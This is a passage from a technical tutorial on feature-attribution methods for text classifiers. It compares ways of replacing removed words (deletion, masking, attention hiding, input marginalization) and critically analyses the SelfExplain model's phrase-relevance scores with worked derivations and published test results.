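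Correcting the overconfidence directly does not help. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant so that average confidence matches accuracy. Wallace and colleagues saw no improvement from it, because it lowers the confidence for the full text and the shortened text alike. With two classes, it can't change how the words rank in importance, because dividing by a positive constant keeps the shortened texts' probabilities in the same order.

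Conformity doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. When a review expressed its praise in four different ways, removing one of them left the neighbours almost unchanged, and sometimes no word received a significant score. Wallace and colleagues accept this limitation in return for greater precision, and note that ordinary leave-one-out finds more of the relevant words because it responds to every small change in the output.

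## What to put in place of a removed phrase

The leave-one-out formula needs the classifier's probability for the text without a phrase. A classifier can only process an actual input, though, so someone has to decide what fills the gap. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this decision explicit with a function that they call Replace:

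score = f(x)_ŷ − f(Replace(x, e))_ŷ

ŷ is the predicted class, and e is 1 for each token (a word or piece of a word) that is kept and 0 for each one that is removed. Choosing Replace is like choosing the reference in DeepLIFT.

### Five ways to fill the gap

Suppose we want to remove "not" from "the film is not interesting".

| Replacement | What the model receives | What changes besides the word |
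|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the film is interesting" | The text is shorter, later words move forward, and the grammar may break |
| Zero vector | Five positions, the fourth filled with zeros | Length and positions stay the same, but no real word has this embedding |
| Unknown or mask token | The sentence with a special symbol in fourth place | Length and positions stay the same, but the symbol may be new to the classifier |
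| Hiding from attention | All five words, but the others cannot draw on the fourth | The remaining words keep their positions, with a hole between them |
| Substitutes from a language model | "the film is very interesting", "the film is quite interesting" and so on | The grammar usually survives, but the new words have meanings of their own |

Deleting a word can leave a fluent sentence. Removing "not" from "The film is not interesting" reverses the meaning, so the score is the difference between the classifier's outputs for a claim and its denial. Removing "interesting" instead leaves the fragment "The film is not".

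Hiding a token from attention works only in transformers, which build each token's representation from weighted contributions of the others. The method sets the hidden token's weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Hase and colleagues explain in the supplement to their paper that this differs from deletion because the remaining tokens keep their position numbers. The method must hide the token in every layer. Otherwise, neighbouring tokens could pick up its meaning in one layer and pass it on in the next.

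The label "zero" can be misleading because some papers use it for token number zero in the vocabulary, which in BERT is the symbol that pads short texts to a fixed length. This symbol has its own embedding, so it is not the same as a vector of zeros.

### When the classifier reacts to the gap

Classifiers usually learn from complete texts, so a text with a phrase removed may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output may then depend on the strangeness of the input as well as on the missing meaning. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier's probability was 0.979 for the full sentence and 0.890 when the padding symbol replaced the second comma. The comma therefore scores 0.089, although it contains no praise.

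Hase and colleagues argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changes the prediction. They therefore find it unsatisfactory to describe the problem, as people often do, as one of separating the effect of lost information from that of an unfamiliar input. They see the problem as a mismatch between what readers expect the score to reflect, which is what the model learned from its data about the word, and what it actually reflects. On unfamiliar inputs, the score also depends on the random starting weights and on settings that the developer chose. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

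Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. If we replace the word with the mask symbol, we compare the model's output for every word with its output for the mask alone, which nothing in the dictionary determines. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but the first gives the mask 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. "Superb" then scores 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about the word.

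### Comparing the replacements, and training on gaps

To compare the five replacements, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa on film-review sentences and on natural language inference, with ten random seeds each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Removing tokens lowers accuracy with any replacement, but they chose the tokens independently of the replacement, so differences in accuracy between replacements should reflect how well the models handle each one.

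Hiding tokens from attention and using the mask symbol worked best. Accuracy with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points lower than with the mask symbol, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than hiding. Kim and colleagues had left the mask symbol out of their comparison because it never appears while a classifier is being trained on its task. The symbol does appear in BERT's pretraining, which may be why it worked well here.

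Averaging over substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is only weak evidence that the substituted texts were out of distribution, because a fluent sentence with different words can have a different correct label, and a classifier can then label it correctly and still be counted as wrong. The comparison was also uneven, since according to the supplement, the other four methods used a majority vote over ten random removals per text, while averaging over substitutes used only one because it was so slow.

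Hase and colleagues' main remedy is Counterfactual Training, in which each text appears twice in a batch with the same label, once complete and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This raised accuracy on texts with removed tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements. It also lowered accuracy on complete texts by about 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

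*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and includes a test that masks every token. A model given only masks can do no better than predict the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, so the masks themselves must have been shifting their predictions towards other classes. Including masked texts in the training fixed this without reducing performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as long and was unstable on two of the tasks.

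Training on texts with gaps produces a new model, so its scores do not explain a classifier that is already in use. It may also change what the model relies on. The shortened text keeps its label even if the decisive words are gone. For example, "the film is interesting" would still be labeled negative if it came from "the film is not interesting". This rewards the model for guessing the label from whatever remains. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the most important words found by a random search lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 55.78 points on average and the retrained model's by 31.62. Hase and colleagues attribute the larger drop to unfamiliar inputs. Some of the difference could also arise because the retrained model makes more use of the remaining words.

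### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and fill the gap with real words. Their method, input marginalization, averages the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly stand in the gap:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · p(y | x₋ᵢ, w)

The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The first factor is the probability of w in position i given the rest of the text. BERT supplies this probability, since it was pretrained to fill in masked words. The second factor is the classifier's output with w in that position. The score is the resulting drop in log-odds, with logarithms to base 2. In the example with the comma, "not" would lower the output to 0.457, but BERT assigns it a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average.

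BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and testing each one as a substitute takes a separate run of the classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore skip tokens with a probability below 0.00001. This leaves an average of 791 runs per position, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. For a two-word phrase, the method fills one position and then the other given the first, so 791 candidates for each would take more than 600,000 runs. Longer phrases are practical only with random samples of substitutes.

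Kim and colleagues scored words in film reviews by replacing them with either words suggested by BERT or the padding symbol. Words that human annotators had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with BERT's suggestions and 0.175 with the padding symbol. In positive reviews, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words tagged as positive with BERT's suggestions and 64% with the padding symbol. These comparisons mostly measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgment. In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words with samples from BERT. The classifier's probability fell faster when the scores came from BERT's suggestions than when they came from the padding or unknown symbol.

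A marginalization score depends on which words usually appear in the same place. In one negative review, "bit" weakened "disappointing" and got a negative score for the label "negative", because common alternatives such as "very" would have made the criticism stronger. The score also depends on the language model that proposes substitutes. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned that model, BERT, on film reviews, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier was the same.

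### Words that the context gives away

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that input marginalization is better than deleting the word, a method Kim and colleagues had not included in their comparison. The six tests used film reviews, natural language inference and MultiRC, a set of questions about paragraphs. Two of the tests remove the highest-scoring words and track the predicted label's probability, so a lower number is better.

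| Data | How the test removes words | Marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Substitutes words from BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Language inference | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Language inference | Substitutes words from BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores better when the test uses its own kind of replacement, so the original result in favour of marginalization is weak evidence for it. In two further tests, Pham and colleagues removed or replaced the words each method ranked highest throughout the training data, then retrained the classifier. Deletion was significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. Deletion also agreed better overall with the words people highlighted. When Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, 71%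 of the deletion scores on film reviews changed sign, compared with 62% of the marginalization scores.

They say predictable words cause this insensitivity. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997 from the rest of the sentence. Nearly all the weight in the average then falls on the original text, so the score is close to zero even if the classifier relies on the word. Predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in film reviews, 59% in language inference and 65% in MultiRC.

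A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose BERT guesses a word correctly with a probability of 0.9. The classifier gives its predicted label 0.95 with the word, 0.30 with any of the alternatives and 0.40 with the unknown symbol. Marginalization gives

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

which is a drop of 0.95 − 0.885 = 0.065. The unknown symbol gives a drop of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, more than eight times as much.

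The 0.065 is how far the prediction would move, on average, if we had to guess the word from the rest of the text. The word adds little because the context makes it easy to guess. The 0.55 is how far the prediction moves if the classifier cannot read the word. This second number is closer to what we need to judge whether the classifier relies on the word, but part of it may be a reaction to the replacement symbol.

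Leaving the original word out of the average gives a third answer, 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. Pham and colleagues consider this option but point out that, for a word like "hot", only very unlikely substitutes would remain. The text would be unnatural again, which is the problem marginalization was supposed to solve.

Pham and colleagues also derive that when BERT's first guess is right, its average probability is at least 0.81, so the score can be at most 0.19. But this limit applies to differences in probability, and both teams used log-odds. In the example, the log-odds drop by 1.3 with marginalization and by 4.8 with the unknown symbol. This gap is smaller in relative terms than it is in probability, and only words that are almost certain, like "hot", must score near zero.

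The unnatural text matters more when more words are removed. Deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while LIME, which removes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Filling LIME's gaps with words from BERT improved its scores in the retraining tests, but not its agreement with human highlights. Plain deletion therefore seems good enough on average for single words, but there is more reason to worry about using it for long phrases. Accuracy is also a coarse measure that would miss the comma's effect, since a fall from 0.979 to 0.890 leaves the predicted label the same.

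### Replacement in current language models

Most current language models learn to predict the next token, not to fill in masked ones, so a mask symbol may mean nothing to them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested this with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model. One was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and the other was a general assistant. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens and counted a text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which tokens to replace.

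| Replacement | Fine-tuned classifier | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Unknown symbol | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Mask symbol | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Hiding from attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Substitutes from a language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Hiding tokens from attention was one of the best methods in BERT, but in the assistant it usually produced an out-of-distribution input. These figures measure how improbable the text is under the model, not how much the gap distorts the model's answer. The substitutes were not neutral either, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second model to choose words that would change the predicted label.

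Practice still varies. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. The results for Gemma suggest that this claim needs checking for each model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens from attention because deleting them would shift positions and might change how the text splits into tokens. *Noiser* (2025) adds noise to a token's embedding until the model's output changes. This measures how much distortion the prediction can withstand, rather than the effect of removing the token.

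One practical way to test a replacement is to use it on a randomly chosen passage. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid one random passage of a document and measured how much less probable the model's own response became. Replacing every token of the passage with the average embedding lowered the log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was hidden. This cut the typical token's probability to about 18% of its former value. Using the same number of blank tokens instead lowered the log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, which left the probability at 97%. Because the average embedding would make any passage look essential, *OmniTrace* uses blank tokens for text and compares each result with the effect of hiding the same number of random passages.

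It may also be possible to correct the model's output afterwards. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure how far gaps shift a classifier's predictions overall, using the KL divergence between the class frequencies on gapped and complete inputs. If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews "positive" but 80% of the gapped ones, the divergence is 0.19 nats. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits z:

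corrected logits = Wz + b

The correction fits W and b so that predictions on gapped inputs match those on the complete ones. In tests on medical data, including exam questions given to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this often reduced the shift more than retraining did. But the correction has no information about which words are missing. It is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the gap has removed the evidence for it, so it could hide some of the effect that leave-one-out is meant to measure.

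## SelfExplain: scoring a phrase by subtracting its representation

Deleting a phrase or replacing it, for example with BERT's substitutes, gives the classifier a new input to process. SelfExplain instead runs its encoder once, on the complete sentence, and uses the resulting hidden representations to estimate what the label distribution would be without the phrase. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a replacement.

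SelfExplain needs its own training, so it can't explain a classifier that is already in use. Rajagopal and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained transformer (RoBERTa or XLNet) together with two extra layers. The local layer scores phrases in the input. The global layer retrieves related phrases from the training data, and it matters here only because it adds a term to the loss.

### From a parse tree to phrase vectors

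A parser first divides the sentence into a tree of grammatical phrases. For example, "the film is not interesting" typically splits into "the film" and "is not interesting", and the second phrase contains the smaller phrase "interesting". SelfExplain scores each phrase in the tree.

The tree keeps the number of phrases manageable, since the tree for a 20-word sentence contains at most 19 different phrases of two or more words, including the sentence itself. HEDGE chose its spans by measuring interactions in the classifier, whereas SelfExplain chooses phrases by grammar, regardless of how the classifier uses the words. In the tree above, "not" isn't a separate phrase, so it gets a score only as part of "is not interesting".

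The encoder gives each word i a final-layer vector hᵢ. The vector of phrase j is the mean over its nⱼ words:

uⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ hᵢ

The sentence vector u_S comes from a special token that the encoder adds to every text to represent it as a whole. Rajagopal and colleagues also tried the mean and the sum of the sentence's word vectors, which performed about as well.

### From phrase vectors to relevance scores

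The classifier itself is an ordinary one. With g for the ReLU function, its label distribution is

l = softmax(W_y g(u_S) + b_y)

and the predicted label k is the one with the highest probability. The local layer then takes three steps for each phrase:

1. It subtracts the sentence's activations from the phrase's: tⱼ = g(uⱼ) − g(u_S).
2. It turns the result into a label distribution: sⱼ = softmax(W_v tⱼ + b_v).
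3. It compares the two distributions at the predicted label: rⱼ = l[k] − sⱼ[k].

The weights W_v and biases b_v have the same shapes as W_y and b_y, but the model learns them separately. Rajagopal and colleagues call the score rⱼ the relevance of the phrase, but unlike relevance in LRP, it is not a share of any total.

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being "negative", and the "negative" entry in sⱼ for the phrase "is not interesting" is 0.35. The phrase's relevance is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If sⱼ really is the label distribution without the phrase, this means the same as a leave-one-out score of 0.55.

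The paper describes sⱼ the same way, as the label distribution without the contribution of phrase j. Just before the equations, however, it describes the layer as computing "the contribution solely from" the phrase. If a phrase strongly supports the predicted label, that label should have a high probability given the phrase alone and a low probability without it. Because rⱼ subtracts sⱼ from l, supportive phrases get high scores only if sⱼ is the distribution without the phrase.

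The local layer is also a side branch. The predicted label depends on u_S, W_y and b_y, not on the phrase vectors or relevance scores, so deleting the local layer after training would not change any prediction. The layer can influence predictions only during training, by changing the encoder that both branches share.

### The joint loss

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_Y + βL_L + αL_G

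L_Y is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log l[y], where y is the correct label. For L_L, the local layer combines the distributions of all phrases except the whole sentence and applies the same loss to the result:

L_L = −log Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ[y]

Rajagopal and colleagues specify only that the weights wⱼ are real numbers. The sum is a proper mixture, with probabilities that add up to 1, only if the weights are non-negative and also add up to 1.

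L_G is the corresponding loss for the global layer, which finds the K training phrases whose vectors are most similar to u_S and predicts the label from a weighted sum of those vectors. In the main experiments, K was 5 or 10, and α and β were both 0.1, so each extra term had a tenth of the weight of the classification loss.

The small β limits how much the local layer can reshape the encoder. It does not limit L_L's influence on W_v and b_v in the same way, because they appear in no other term of the loss and are trained only through L_L. No part of the loss uses the classifier's output on a text with a phrase removed.

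### What remains of DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition

SelfExplain only loosely resembles the two methods that motivated it. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the same neuron on the actual input and a reference input. SelfExplain compares two vectors from one run on one input, and subtracts the vector that represents the whole sentence. A DeepLIFT reference is supposed to be neutral, whereas the sentence vector contains everything the explanation is meant to account for.

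SelfExplain also has no equivalent of the root points of Montavon and colleagues. The classifier's output at u_S is the prediction itself, which is never zero because a softmax gives every class a positive probability.

Both older methods also trace their scores back to the input, whereas SelfExplain scores the last layer's vectors at certain word positions. It has no rule for determining how much those vectors depend on the words originally in those positions.

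| Method | What it subtracts | Runs of the network for J phrases | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Reference activations from actual activations | 2 forward, 1 backward | The output's difference-from-reference |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | A root point from each neuron's inputs | 1 forward, 1 backward | The output, if no biases absorb relevance |
| Leave-one-out | The output without the phrase from the full output | J + 1 forward | No fixed total |
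| SelfExplain | The sentence vector from the phrase vector | 1 forward | No fixed total |

Adding up SelfExplain's scores would hardly give a meaningful total, because some of its phrases contain others. For one review, the top phrases included both "much to enjoy" and "to enjoy", so the sum would count "to enjoy" twice. Even for phrases that don't overlap, the equations do not tie the sum of the scores to the output.

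### Subtraction after the last layer is not removal

Leave-one-out re-encodes the text without the phrase, so the phrase does not affect the remaining words' vectors. SelfExplain encodes the text only once and subtracts the phrase's representation after all the attention layers have mixed information from the other words into each word's vector.

In "the film is not interesting", the final vector of "interesting" probably also reflects "not", and the sentence vector reflects both words together. Subtracting the vector of "interesting" can therefore remove part of the negation and leave some of the effect of "interesting" on the rest of the sentence. Hiding a token from attention in every layer prevents this mixing, but SelfExplain subtracts the vector only after the mixing is complete.

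Li and colleagues also set hidden units to zero in some experiments. They then run the remaining trained layers on the altered values, so the result is an actual output of the model they want to explain. The nearest equivalent here would be to pass g(u_S) − g(uⱼ) through the classifier's own last layer, but SelfExplain passes g(uⱼ) − g(u_S) through a different layer.

Subtraction would match leave-one-out exactly if g(u_S) were the sum of the contributions g(uⱼ) of non-overlapping phrases and no phrase's contribution depended on the others. Then g(u_S) − g(uⱼ) would be what the classifier receives when phrase j is missing. This is the linear case again, in which attribution methods agree. In a transformer, attention makes each phrase's contribution depend on the others, and SelfExplain departs further from the linear case by averaging word vectors instead of adding them.

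Averaging matters because it discards the length of the phrase. Leave aside context and the ReLU, and let u_S be the mean of all T word vectors in the sentence. Removing a phrase of n words leaves words whose mean is

u_S + (n / (T − n)) (u_S − uⱼ)

In a 20-word sentence, the factor in front of the difference is 2/18, or about 0.11, for a two-word phrase and 1 for a ten-word phrase, so removing a short phrase should move the sentence vector only a little. SelfExplain leaves out both the starting point u_S and the factor, so a two-word phrase and a ten-word phrase with the same mean vector get the same relevance.

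*Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2022) reuses the local layer to find key phrases in long documents, but adds the word vectors of a phrase instead of averaging them. Length then affects the score, though not necessarily in the right way, since scores can differ because of length alone. If every word vector were equal to the sentence vector, a one-word phrase would give tⱼ = 0 and a five-word phrase would give tⱼ = 4g(u_S).

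SelfExplain has two advantages over leave-one-out. The first is speed. RoBERTa's base version has hidden vectors of 768 numbers, so with two classes each additional phrase takes about 1,500 multiplications, which is negligible next to another run of the encoder. (Joshi and colleagues still found that scoring every phrase in a long document took too much computation, so they score only noun phrases.) The second is that W_v processes the same kind of vector in training and in use, which avoids leave-one-out's problem with unfamiliar inputs. But training the layer to predict labels from such vectors doesn't guarantee that its predictions match those the classifier would make without the phrase.

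### Derivation 1: W_v decides whether the subtraction means removal

Three consequences follow from the published equations, although Rajagopal and colleagues do not discuss them. The first concerns the direction of the subtraction. To take a phrase out of a sentence, one would subtract the phrase from the sentence, but tⱼ is the phrase minus the sentence. Passing the difference in the expected direction through the classifier's last layer gives

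W_y (g(u_S) − g(uⱼ)) + b_y = −W_y tⱼ + b_y

So sⱼ can be read as the prediction with phrase j removed if W_v = −W_y and b_v = b_y, or if the learned values act similarly. The architecture does not link W_v to W_y.

A small example shows how much this matters. The vectors have two dimensions and all biases are zero. The activations h₁ and h₂ are the logits for "positive" and "negative", so the difference between the logits is h₁ − h₂. For the sentence, g(u_S) = (2, 1), so the difference is 1 and the probability of "positive" is 0.73.

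Phrase A has the activations (1.5, 0.2). Its difference is 1.3, which indicates "positive". Phrase B has the activations (0.3, 0.8). Its difference is −0.5, which indicates "negative". The table adds two artificial phrases for comparison, one with no activation and one with the same activations as the sentence.

| | Phrase A | Phrase B | No activation | Same as sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(uⱼ) | (1.5, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
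| tⱼ | (−0.5, −0.8) | (−1.7, −0.2) | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| sⱼ for "positive", if W_v = −W_y | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Relevance, if W_v = −W_y | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.23 |
| sⱼ for "positive", if W_v = W_y | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Relevance, if W_v = W_y | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

With W_v = −W_y, the scores match what removing each phrase should do. Removing A, the positive phrase, lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.73 to 0.43. Removing B raises it to 0.82, and removing a phrase with no activation changes nothing. With W_v = W_y, the ranking reverses, although the encoder, the classifier and the prediction are the same. B gets the highest relevance for the label "positive" even though it points towards "negative", and even the phrase with no activation scores 0.46.

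Only L_L affects W_v, so training favours whichever of the two predicts the correct label better. Suppose the sentence is positive and the two phrases have equal weight in the mixture. The mixture then gives "positive" a probability of 0.62 with W_v = −W_y and 0.38 with W_v = W_y, so the loss is lower with W_v = −W_y, the sense of removal.

That outcome depends on the phrases. Suppose B is replaced with a phrase C that has activations (2.5, 0.5), a difference of 2 in favour of "positive". The mixture of A and C gives "positive" 0.35 with W_v = −W_y and 0.65 with W_v = W_y, so the loss is now lower with W_v = W_y, the reverse of the result with B. With W_v = W_y, A has a relevance of 0.16 and C has 0, although C is more strongly positive.

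The sign thus depends on whether the sentence vector or the phrase vectors encode the label more strongly. If the sentence vector does, as with A and B, training pushes W_v towards the sign that matches removal. This is probably more common, because L_Y trains the sentence vector directly to predict the label. But that sign would be a by-product of learning to predict labels, and the equations do not guarantee it.

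*LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that shares two authors with SelfExplain, reverses the subtraction and defines tⱼ as the sentence minus the phrase. This order fits the idea of removal better, but the layer can learn to produce the same results either way, because reversing the sign of tⱼ and of every weight in W_v leaves sⱼ unchanged. The order would matter only if the local layer had to use the classifier's own weights W_y.

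### Derivation 2: the ranking depends on sⱼ alone

Within one sentence, l[k] is the same for every phrase, so the phrase with the lowest sⱼ[k] has the highest relevance. The classifier's output on the full text does not affect the order of the phrases.

Leave-one-out has the same property, since the probability for the full text is also constant. But in leave-one-out the shortened texts go through the classifier that made the prediction, whereas in SelfExplain they would have to go through W_v, and W_y affects the ranking only by determining the predicted label. Replacing W_y with other weights that predict the same label would leave the phrases in the same order, much as the z⁺ heatmaps stayed the same when the later layers changed.

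With two classes, the subtraction itself has no effect on the order either. Let v be the weights in W_v for the predicted label minus those for the other label, and c the corresponding difference in biases. The log-odds of the predicted label in sⱼ are

v · g(uⱼ) − v · g(u_S) + c

Only the first term differs between phrases, so for given weights SelfExplain would rank the phrases of a film review in the same order without the sentence vector. In the example with W_v = −W_y, the first term is −1.3 for A and 0.5 for B, which puts A first. With two classes, the activation difference, which SelfExplain takes from DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition, therefore affects only the level of the scores and the course of training. With three or more classes, the sentence vector can change the order because it shifts each class's logit by a different amount.

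The level still matters to anyone who uses a cut-off. Joshi and colleagues train the model to predict a document's topics and keep every noun phrase with a positive relevance for a predicted topic, meaning that sⱼ gives the topic a lower probability than the classifier does. Zero is a natural cut-off if sⱼ is the distribution without the phrase, because a positive score then means that the phrase supported the topic. Otherwise zero has no special meaning. The phrase with no activation in the example would be dropped with W_v = −W_y and score well above zero with W_v = W_y.

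### Derivation 3: the loss rewards predicting the correct label without the phrase

L_L is small when the mixture of the sⱼ gives the correct label a high probability. The true distribution for a text without one of its phrases need not do that. If a review is negative only because of the phrase "is not interesting", the classifier should be undecided without that phrase.

Suppose such a review has four phrases with equal weights, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Three phrases are irrelevant, so their sⱼ for that label is also 0.95. The decisive phrase has an sⱼ of 0.50, so its relevance is 0.45. The mixture gives the correct label a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.18. If the decisive phrase's sⱼ rose to 0.95, the loss would fall to 0.05 and the phrase's relevance to zero. Training therefore favors removing the difference that the explanation is supposed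 to show.

With proper mixture weights, L_L reaches zero only when every phrase with a positive weight gives the correct label a probability of 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, no such phrase could then have a positive relevance for a correct prediction. Real training stops well short of this. The same W_v is used for many different sentences, and the model can also reduce the loss by giving a decisive phrase less weight in the mixture. Useful differences between phrases can remain, even though this term in the loss tends to reduce them.

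The pressure also varies with the loss weights. Joshi and colleagues weighted the phrase loss and the classification loss equally, while Rajagopal and colleagues used a ratio of one to ten. W_v appears only in the phrase loss, so giving that loss a larger share should mainly affect the encoder, training it more strongly to put the label into the differences between phrase and sentence vectors.

Ahia and colleagues add a loss that has the opposite effect. They found that SelfExplain's explanations often didn't fit the predicted label. For example, when a tweet was classified as toxic because it called someone "the biggest idiot", the explanation was a phrase about the planet. They therefore use a list of words related to the task, such as insults. For every phrase that contains a listed word, the new term is the KL divergence between sⱼ and a uniform distribution, which trains the model to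 give the labels similar probabilities when such a phrase is absent. In the settings they tried, this term has at least eight times the weight of the phrase loss.

This is the only version of the three that trains sⱼ to behave like a distribution without a phrase, but the target comes from the word list, not the classifier. If a tweet contains two insults, a classifier would probably still classify it as toxic with one removed, so the true distribution without that insult is far from uniform. The added loss still pushes sⱼ towards 0.5 for both insults, so both get a high relevance, whereas leave-one-out would score each near zero. Readers may well find these scores more helpful, but they reflect the word list more than what the classifier would do without the phrase.

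Ahia and colleagues acknowledge that SelfExplain's explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, but they consider the method more faithful by design than others because training aligns the local layer's output with the classifier's. This alignment concerns only the label, and two local layers can predict the same label from their mixtures while ranking the phrases in opposite orders. Agreement on the label is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on the cited phrase.

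## What the tests of SelfExplain show

The equations don't determine what W_v learns, so only tests can show whether SelfExplain's scores behave like removal scores. Jacovi and Goldberg say that every model with built-in explanations needs such tests. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, and point out that researchers had called attention inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on that claim. Rajagopal and colleagues tested SelfExplain in several ways, mostly on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

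### Accuracy, and agreement between the layers

Rajagopal and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet and RoBERTa on five datasets, with and without the two extra layers. SST-5 has sentences from film reviews, sorted into five sentiment classes. TREC-6 and TREC-50 have questions sorted into 6 and 50 types, and SUBJ has subjective and objective sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

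| Data | XLNet | with SelfExplain | RoBERTa | with SelfExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| SST-5 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| TREC-6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| TREC-50 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| SUBJ | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 96.3 |

Most of these differences are tiny. The SST-2 figures come from a development set of 872 sentences, so RoBERTa's gain is about three more sentences classified correctly and XLNet's is about ten. XLNet's drop on TREC-6 is one question out of 500. Rajagopal and colleagues also report the best of several settings for the loss weights and give no spread over random seeds. The results support the claim that the layers don't reduce accuracy, but they are weak evidence that the layers improve it.

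The ablation on SST-2 supports the same conclusion. XLNet reached 94.3% accuracy with the local layer alone and 94.0% with the global layer alone. With RoBERTa, either layer alone left accuracy at 94.8%. Ahia and colleagues later dropped the global layer from their own version because it made no difference in their first experiments.

The small gains did not carry over to other data. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SelfExplain with RoBERTa on seven datasets, including beer reviews, news and tweets. It was 0.1 to 1.6 points less accurate than plain RoBERTa on six of them and 0.1 points more accurate on the seventh. It was more accurate than ProtoTEx, which classifies a text by its distance to learned prototypes, on five datasets, and less accurate than the paper's new model, ECO-Concept, on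 all seven. ECO-Concept learns 20 concepts that recur across texts and uses a language model to check that people could understand them. Sun and colleagues left SelfExplain out of their comparison of concept quality because each of its concepts is a single piece of text that cannot be summarized further.

None of this bears on the phrase scores, because the trained classifier makes its predictions without the local layer.

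Rajagopal and colleagues also checked whether the layers predict the same label as the main classifier. On SST-2 with XLNet, the local layer's agreement with the main classifier was 96.6% (measured by F1). They take this to confirm that the phrases lead to the same predictions. But the local layer and the main classifier learn from the same labels, and any two classifiers that each get 94.6% of a two-class task right must agree on at least 89.2% of the sentences. Agreement on the label also doesn't show that the phrases are in the right order.

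### Training a new classifier on the top phrases

The sufficiency test asks whether the top phrases are enough to recover the label. It uses FRESH, a method that Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced for a different purpose. FRESH works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and score the words of each text by any attribution method.
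2. Keep the highest-scoring words and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier that reads only the words that are left.

The kept words are the new classifier's only input, so in one sense they explain it faithfully. Jain and colleagues stress that the scores in step 1 need not be faithful to the original classifier.

Rajagopal and colleagues used the new classifier's accuracy to evaluate the scores. They kept at most two phrases from each sentence, totaling no more than 20% of it, which is three or four words on average.

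| What the new classifier reads | Score |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 |
| Top phrases from SelfExplain's local layer | 0.84 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.81 |
| Words with the largest gradients | 0.68–0.70 |
| Words chosen by two earlier select-then-classify models | 0.59–0.74 |
| Training phrases from SelfExplain's global layer | 0.93 |

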